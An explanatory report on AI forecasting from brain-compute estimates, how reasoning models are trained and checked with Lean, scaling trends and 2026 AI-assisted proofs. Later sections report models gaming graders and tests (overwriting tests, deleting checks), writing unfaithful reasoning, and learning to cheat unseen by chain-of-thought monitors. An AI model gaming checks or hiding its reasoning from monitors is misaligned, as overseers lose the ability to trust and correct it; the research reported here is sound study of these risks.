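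In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The most careful estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its main method is to count the signals passed between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 2 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of one signal, the total is between about 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10 per cent likely that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

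By that measure, the hardware already existed in 2020, when a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a Japanese supercomputer could do 4 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith warned that the estimate only applies "given the right software", which might be very hard to create. Running a system also takes far less computation than training it. One image-recognition network uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much.

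### From computing power to dates

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra based her forecast on how many FLOP it would take to train "transformative" AI, which could raise world economic growth from about 3 per cent a year to about 30. She used several guesses, which she called anchors. Three of them assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain and differ in the horizon, which is roughly how long the system has to work before its trainers can tell whether it did well. The table gives the middle estimate for each, assuming the methods of 2020.

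| Anchor | Basis | FLOP needed for training |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's calculation from birth to age 32 (10²⁴ FLOP), times 1,000 | 10²⁷, which she raised to 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | Tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | Tasks lasting hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | Tasks lasting about a year | 10³⁸ |
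| Evolution | All the calculation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The last figure matches the corrected one above, since 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra raised the lifetime figure because rich companies could probably have built such a system already if so little computation were enough.

She then estimated how fast spending on training would grow, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount of computing needed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

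AI companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, so the figure for 2026 here is a rough estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, at about 10²³ FLOP, and the growth in training computation since then at 3.6 times a year. Six years of that growth gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 200 times what a brain does in 32 years on Carlsmith's figure. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. With the methods of 2020, the same results would therefore have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is more than the lifetime anchor but about a sixtieth of the short-horizon one.

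### How these forecasts have fared

| Forecaster | Date made | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1976 | Human equivalence within reach in about ten years | Missed |
| Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalling his view | Mid-1980s | 10¹³ operations a second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 | Met by 2020 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s | Open |
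| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 | Open |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI, even chance by 2052 | Open |

By his own account, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's power from 10¹² to 10¹³ and then 10¹⁴ operations a second, and moved his predicted date from the mid-1980s to about 2030. He had at first assumed that somebody would pay for an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Instead, the computers available to AI researchers got cheaper but stayed at about a million instructions a second until around 1990.

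His hardware forecast from the mid-1980s came true, but human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware. This supports Chalmers, who wrote in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and that extrapolating hardware was therefore a poor guide. But Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that software mattered and made further arguments about it. Kurzweil based his date partly on when people would be able to emulate a brain.

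But the contrast between hardware and software is less sharp than Chalmers made it. Training turns computation and data into software that, as Carlsmith notes, nobody would otherwise know how to write. Moravec anticipated this in 1998, observing that programs on faster machines had so many settings that learning adjusted them better than an overburdened programmer could. More computing power therefore helps with the software problem too, but only if someone has a learning method that can use it, and McCarthy was right that the ideas of 1976 were not enough.

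Volunteers gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 a respectable score, which is some evidence that he extrapolates computing trends well. It's much weaker evidence for his date for human-level AI, which depends on more than those trends.

Cotra's forecast has probably erred in the other direction. By 2022 she had brought her own median date forward to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to algorithms. She expected them to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year. Her main source was a study of how quickly the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen. That task was already easy by 2020, so there was less left to improve. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

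According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected effective computation, which counts both hardware and algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Getting from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon anchor would take about 21 years at the expected rate, until about 2041, and about 11 at the actual rate, until about 2031. John Crox recalculated a later version of the model with measured growth rates and got 2030. Almost half of the growth came from algorithms, so Chalmers was right to emphasise software, though it improved much faster than his expectations implied.

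None of this shows that the anchors were right. The methods of 2020 could need far more or far less than 10³⁴ FLOP, and no one can check until transformative AI arrives. The growth rates can't last indefinitely, because part of the growth came from companies spending more each year.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra, offered a more modest defence in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, arguing that the method is useful for ruling out extreme dates. The evolution anchor is the natural upper limit, since redoing all of evolution's work ought to be enough. But that is only true if one Earth's worth of evolution usually produces intelligence, and we can't assume it does because of the observation selection effect.

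## How do present AI systems reason?

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power assume that engineers have a learning method that can turn computation into ability. In the method behind the leading systems of late 2026, developers first train a large language model to predict how passages of text continue, then train it on problems whose answers a program can check. The finished model writes out intermediate steps and often attempts a problem many times. Where possible, a checker selects an attempt that works.

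### Learning from text

A language model takes in a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model receives "I really like" and is scored on the probability it gave to "chocolate". In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program repeats this scoring for trillions of tokens and adjusts the network's billions of numbers so that the model gives the right tokens higher probabilities. The model's average error, or loss, is the mean of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30.

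A network learns facts during pretraining because it needs them to predict text well. If a story says that a boy's toy box is in the pen, the next sentence is more likely to mention his little sister than ink, because "pen" here means a playpen. A network trained on enough stories will reflect that, although nobody gives it a rule about the size of pens. Cyc's staff spent decades entering such facts by hand. Pretraining removes the need to write knowledge down as rules, at least for subjects that people have written about at length.

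What the network learns is still unreliable where text is scarce or wrong, and an engineer can't simply look up an error and delete it, as Cyc's staff could. The frame problem also remains, though it is smaller. A model will normally predict that a block keeps its colour when somebody moves it, but it isn't guaranteed to keep track of every change in a long plan.

### Writing out the steps

A standard network does about the same amount of calculation for each token it produces, so it does very little for a one-word answer, even to a hard question. Written steps help because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Turing's human calculator used paper for much the same reason. To multiply 17 by 24, the model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two.

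Present AI systems can reason by writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4 was already good at using chains of thought, which led the company to train later models specifically to reason this way. But errors build up in long chains unless something corrects them.

### Training on answers that a program can check

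The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits reasoning models' recent progress to a version in which a program checks and scores each answer. In a simple form, the model writes 16 solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Over many problems, the model learns which steps tend to lead to correct answers, and it may also learn to check a result or abandon an approach that isn't working.

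The same training procedure works for algebra and programming, as long as there are problems with checkable answers. This partly answers Lighthill's complaint that people had to supply the heuristics for each subject by hand.

Like any heuristic, though, this guidance reduces the combinatorial explosion but does not eliminate it. If a trained model chooses a good step 80 per cent of the time, about one attempt in 87 completes a 20-step proof, but only about one in five billion completes a 100-step proof.

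Figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) suggest how much this training adds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of many tests. The table gives the numbers that IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* took from his article. A lower loss and a higher index are better.

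| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predicted text almost equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. But according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more computation per question within the same few months, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

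### Many attempts, and a way to choose

If one attempt in 87 succeeds, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 69 per cent. The extra attempts help only if something can identify a successful one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways of spending extra computation on a question: extending one line of reasoning, collecting many finished answers and then voting on or checking them, and searching among partial solutions. Voting needs no checker, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong.

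The usual checker for computer programs is a test suite, a set of inputs with known correct outputs. It can miss errors because it tries only some inputs. For example, an absolute-value routine that fails only on −2,147,483,648 will pass if the tests are −5, 0 and 7. Mathematics has a much stricter checker, the proof assistant, which verifies every step of a formally written proof.

### One theorem, from statement to accepted proof

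Most of this work uses the proof assistant Lean. The user writes a theorem in Lean's formal language and then a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. Lean turns these into a detailed proof, and a small core program, the kernel, checks it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives an example in which a single command proves b = a from the assumption a = b.

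The best-known early system of this kind was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose method Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a language model translated about a million ordinary problems into Lean, which gave AlphaProof some 80 million statements to practise on. For a hard problem, AlphaProof also generated variants and trained on those before trying the original again. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but some took up to three days, while human contestants get nine hours in all. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that by the December 2025 Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, one of AlphaProof's successors could solve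 11 of the 12 problems and two others could solve all 12.

The process is easier to see in a smaller system, because its developers published a complete exchange with Lean. In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Kimina-Prover, to repair its own failed proofs. One problem was to show that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every whole number n ≥ 0. The first three values of the expression are 24, 36 and 84.

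The first attempt had a sound plan, which was to show that 4ⁿ⁺¹ always leaves remainder 4 when divided by 12. Since 20 leaves remainder 8, and 4 + 8 = 12, the sum 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 would then be divisible by 12. The attempt used induction, which means proving a first case and then showing that each case implies the next. But the induction was on the exponent and started at 0, where the claim fails because 4⁰ is 1. The exponent n + 1 is always at least 1. The attempt included this fact, but its induction did not use it.

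Lean returned three error messages. For exponent 0, the proof had reduced the case to an impossibility, leaving "False" as the goal still to prove. In the next case, one command was left over after everything was proved. The final addition was unfinished, probably because the remainder of 4ⁿ⁺¹ was written in a notation that the simplifying command did not use.

The model received its failed proof with these messages inserted at the relevant lines. Before writing any code, it planned a new proof of the whole claim by induction on n. For n = 0, the sum is 24. If 4ᵏ⁺¹ + 20 is divisible by 12, then 4ᵏ⁺¹ leaves remainder 4 when divided by 12. Multiplying that remainder by 4 gives 16, which again leaves remainder 4. Adding 20 then gives 24, which is divisible by 12.

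In the final check, Lean accepted the new proof, but the model explained the earlier failure poorly. It wrote that having to prove "False" made no sense, suggested that a simplifying command might be the cause, and never mentioned that 4⁰ is 1. The poor explanation doesn't affect the theorem, because Lean checks only the proof.

A proof that Lean accepts may still not prove the intended theorem. A program could change the theorem to an easier one, add a convenient axiom, or mark a gap in the proof with the word "sorry", which produces only a warning. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for proving programs correct. The theorem must stay the same character for character, the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and Lean checks it again from scratch in a clean copy. In one case Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, needed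 three official checks and about two minutes to write a proof of some 150 lines.

With these precautions, checking practically eliminates errors in long proofs, but it doesn't catch errors in translating the theorem into Lean. If the Lean version accidentally requires n to be both below 3 and above 5, any conclusion follows from those contradictory requirements, so a valid proof tells us nothing about the original theorem.

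Repairing failed proofs is also a better way to search than starting again each time. Before the new training, Kimina-Prover solved 10 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, whether it had 64 or 256 attempts at each. A larger prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved 32 by direct attempts and 46 when it could revise failures. After further training on its own successful repairs, it solved 63. On an easier set, where it already proved 84 per cent of the problems, the training and the revisions made almost no difference. Li and colleagues also trained a network to judge which failed attempts were worth revising, and on one Putnam problem this cut the search from 45 attempts to 5.

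Models are not automatically good at repairing broken proofs. Wang, Chess and colleagues (*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, 2026) damaged 39,492 correct proofs in various ways to make about 260,000 broken ones. Before training on these examples, a general model with 4 billion parameters repaired 1.1 per cent of the proofs in a test set in one try. After training, it repaired 27.4 per cent.

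### Does scaling continue?

Scaling is the regular improvement of models as developers use larger networks, more data and more computation. In the form that *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives, the loss L of a network with N adjustable numbers is roughly

L(N) ∝ N^(−α),

and similar relations hold for data and computation. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.05, using ten times as much would cut the loss by 11 per cent, and the next 11 per cent would take ten times as much again. The loss can't fall to zero, because nobody could predict every word of a text, and no one knows where the floor is.

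In 2025 many people concluded that this had stopped working. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed its users, and that Epoch AI estimates GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than its predecessor. The article describes the change as a pause that happened because companies were short of chips and had found cheaper ways to improve their models.

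In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' loss on a fixed sample of the company's code, and the figures support that reading. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which is equivalent to giving every correct token a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. When a model reached about 0.76, equivalent to 47 per cent, it began to solve open problems in mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

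Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact. But Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which was trained separately and divides text the same way as OpenAI's recent models, had a loss of 0.819 on the same sample, so a loss well below GPT-4's is not unique to OpenAI's training.

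The figures are also weaker evidence for the formula than they look, because they plot loss against the date and not against computation, as Raschka would have preferred. OpenAI attributes the recent acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, so better methods may account for much of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effects of better text and better model designs by training small models with the methods and text collections of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better text cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so the proportions may differ at full scale.

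According to IT之家, Kaplan also said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The extrapolated figure of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for that year's largest training runs may therefore be too high, at least for Anthropic.

So pretraining was still improving in late 2026, and faster than before. But we can't tell from the loss what a model will be able to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level.

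Giving a system more time on each problem also still improves results, but how much depends on how the system uses the time. Kimina-Prover gained nothing from four times as many fresh attempts, while Goedel-Prover improved by revising its failed ones. For models in general, Epoch AI found that reasoning models made a one-time jump on three of its four measures and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, but it found no acceleration on the fourth.

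### Where nothing can check the answer

Today's training works best on problems where a program can test the answer. No program reliably tests whether a business plan is wise or an essay is fair, so developers use another language model to grade such work, usually with a written list of criteria called a rubric.

Models trained to score well with a grader can learn to exploit its mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models on medical and science questions with a weak grader and a strong one. The weak grader agreed with a reference panel of graders 76 to 82 per cent of the time, and the strong one 92 per cent. With the weak grader, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong grader, the gap was smaller but never closed.

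Exact checkers also have gaps. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists cases in which models trained to write programs passed by overwriting the tests, deleting checks or ending the program early. It also describes subtler gaming in puzzles that ask for a general rule. The checker accepts any answer that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, so a model can pass by listing the positive examples without giving a rule. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that rewarding only the final answer may encourage models to guess and then confirm the guess, but it doesn't test this.

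### Do the written steps show how a model reached its answer?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. One way to test this is to cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or replace it with meaningless filler, then see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't need the steps. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that larger models did better in early tests of this sort, but *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that they did worse. Lanham and colleagues, who ran the original experiments in 2023, also concluded that larger models did worse.

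In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the clue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. They also trained a model by rewarding it for following clues to wrong answers. It learned to follow the clue on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned the clue less than 2 per cent of the time.

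Models can easily use the hints in such tests without writing anything down, so the results probably understate how much the written steps matter on hard problems. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between easier and harder questions by using models' internal activity to detect when an answer was settled. Stopping a model at that point hardly changed its accuracy, and cut the text by up to 80 per cent on general-knowledge questions but only 30 per cent on difficult science questions.

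Written steps can therefore be useful evidence even when they are incomplete. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when given the written reasoning and 60 per cent when given only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

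Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become harder as models become more capable. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling the content of its written steps when asked to. He still expects that monitoring can catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with tests, if the monitoring models become more capable too.

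## What has machine reasoning achieved, and where does it fail?

In 2026 AI systems had their greatest successes in mathematics, where developers can combine many attempts with an exact checker more easily than in almost any other subject. In May a model answered a question from 1946 about points in a plane. By the end of November AI systems had also settled famous problems in algebra, computing, fluid mechanics and number theory. These results fulfil even a strict reading of Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, though 59 years late.

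### Pairs of points at distance one

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each inner point has four neighbours at distance one, which gives about 2*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid until one unit equals √65 spacings gives each inner point 16 such neighbours, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A large grid then has about 8*n* pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give even more pairs, but the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

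On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The points again come from a kind of grid, but this one is built from much richer number systems than the whole numbers. A 1960s theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich guarantees that there are infinitely many suitable systems.

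In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), nine mathematicians report that the model produced the mathematics in one go, and that people then improved the explanation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The mathematicians checked the proof by hand and simplified it. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version of the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. This version assumes two older theorems without proving them, and its developers compared both with the original publications.

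A different system later reached the same central idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem with no internet access. The system carried partial results and failed attempts forward over 15 rounds and ended with a 22-page draft. This makes it less likely that the first solution was luck, although the researchers chose the problem after OpenAI had shown that a model could solve it. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called OpenAI's result the first one produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself.

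### The Jacobian conjecture, worked through

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and another reverses it by sending (u, v) to (u, v − u²). The map from (x, y) to (x, y²) cannot be reversed, because (0, 1) and (0, −1) both go to (0, 1).

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point. It is 1 everywhere for the reversible map above. For the other map it is 2y, which is zero along the line y = 0, where the map folds the plane over. A map is reversible near any point where its determinant isn't zero. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then some polynomial map reverses it everywhere.

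Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional case in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller the general one in 1939. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, several people announced proofs, including the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, but all the proofs contained subtle errors.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, add that his announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The map sends (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where:

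- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has to check that the map merges points and that its determinant never changes. Merging is the easier part. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the middle one, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

- u = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
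- v = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Since three points land on one, no map can send them all back.

To find the determinant, one needs the rate at which each of u, v and w changes with each of x, y and z. At points where y and z are zero, the nine rates are simple:

| | with x | with y | with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 1 | 3x |
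| w | 2 | −3x² | −x³ |

The top row has a single non-zero entry, so the determinant is 1 × (0 × (−3x²) − 1 × 2) = −2, whatever x is. At other points the calculation is longer, but the determinant is still −2, which algebra software confirms almost instantly.

The map is easy to check but very hard to find. A determinant of this size could contain 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel, while a general map of the same degree has only 360 adjustable coefficients. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, describes brute force as highly unlikely to find such a map.

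Mathematicians soon worked out why it exists. The product of a linear expression and a quadratic one is a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) comes from three such pairs, because any of its factors can be the linear expression, so multiplication sends three inputs to the same output. But near each of those inputs, the output determines the input. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move slightly, and it stays clear which root belongs to the linear expression as long as the two expressions share no root. The remaining task is to find a slice of these inputs that forms ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirmed by calculation that one slice works, though he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

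Ramos and his colleagues checked the example in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and others checked it in Lean. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

### Matrices, linear programs and fluids

Multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) with *n* rows each takes about *n*³ multiplications by the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81, and later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. The exponent cannot go below 2, because any method must at least read the entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the lowest possible value. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, and on 24 November it published an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* that outside researchers have re-proved the faster method and that the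 exponent has a formal proof in Lean. For matrices with a million rows, going from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the number of multiplications about fivefold, ignoring constant factors. In the earlier record methods, those factors are so large that nobody uses the methods.

On the same day, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One concerns linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and all the limits are linear. For example, it can work out how much of each product a factory should make from limited steel and labour. Existing efficient methods need more steps when the numbers have more digits. The new algorithm is efficient without needing those extra steps.

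The other concerns the shape enclosed by the limits of such a problem, which is a solid with flat sides and often many dimensions. The simplex method moves along the solid's edges from corner to corner. On a cube, which has six sides, no two corners are more than three edges apart. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that the shortest route between corners is never very long compared with the number of sides and dimensions. The AI-generated disproof means that on some solids the simplex method has no efficient route, however it chooses its steps. The disproof passed Lean's checks, according to accounts published that month by Huiberts and the mathematician Gil Kalai.

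In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem was whether any part of a fluid that obeys the Navier-Stokes equations can start to flow infinitely fast, and Quanta Magazine reports that a tiny part can. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about the proof's origins, which OpenAI denied. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof. OpenAI then released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, before Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November.

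### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion, and a smooth formula called the logarithmic integral overestimates this by 38,263. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked such errors to the zeta function and conjectured that, apart from some easily located exceptions, all the points where this function is zero lie on a single line. If he was right, there is a limit to how far off the formula can be for any range of numbers, and for primes below a trillion that limit is about 1.1 million.

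In August 2026 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an unreleased version of Claude that had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region they could occupy. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had never expected to see even that weaker result in his lifetime.

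Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with Claude. In the accompanying note, he says he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and steered Claude towards the right counterpart in the full problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, using areas of mathematics that he has not mastered. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper.

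The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. The theorem's statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had vetted it, so nobody had to translate it for this proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

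The Riemann hypothesis is proved, though nobody yet understands the whole proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He thought Conrad's view belonged to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and wrote that now "the work on RH can begin". The Clay Institute has not decided about the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

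### Uneven ability

Other work in mathematics advanced much less. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. One is x = 3, y = 5. Drawing the tangent to the curve at that point gives another, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, and repeating the procedure gives endlessly more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate the rest in this way. This curve has rank 1. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine presented the race as evidence of AI's current limits and reported that the searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Even with the new records, nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit.

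Chatbots can get ordinary questions wrong much more often than their success at proving theorems would suggest. Before the American elections of November 2026, a non-profit group tested seven chatbots on voting logistics. NPR reported that 14 per cent of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the testers said they got comparable results on the website.

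Claude was also wrong about its own discovery. A few days after Alpöge's post, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before somebody found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Claude answered that nobody had found one. A model's knowledge comes mainly from text collected before its training ended, and a discovery made in one conversation does not carry over to others. Claude's error was therefore mostly due to missing information, but it also contradicted the user confidently when it could have looked the matter up or said that its knowledge might be out of date.

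Part of the contrast comes from how people use the systems. Developers can run thousands of attempts at a theorem and use Lean to reject the failed ones. Someone who asks a chatbot for a voter registration deadline usually asks once and has to check the answer with the election office.

### Do test scores overstate ability?

For years the main evidence of progress was scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. Landgrebe and Smith, who think human-level AI is impossible, argue that these scores are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its change to the code passes the project's own tests. Companies regularly reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the best score was nearly 80 per cent.

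In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting this score. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 82 of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the answers were in their training data.

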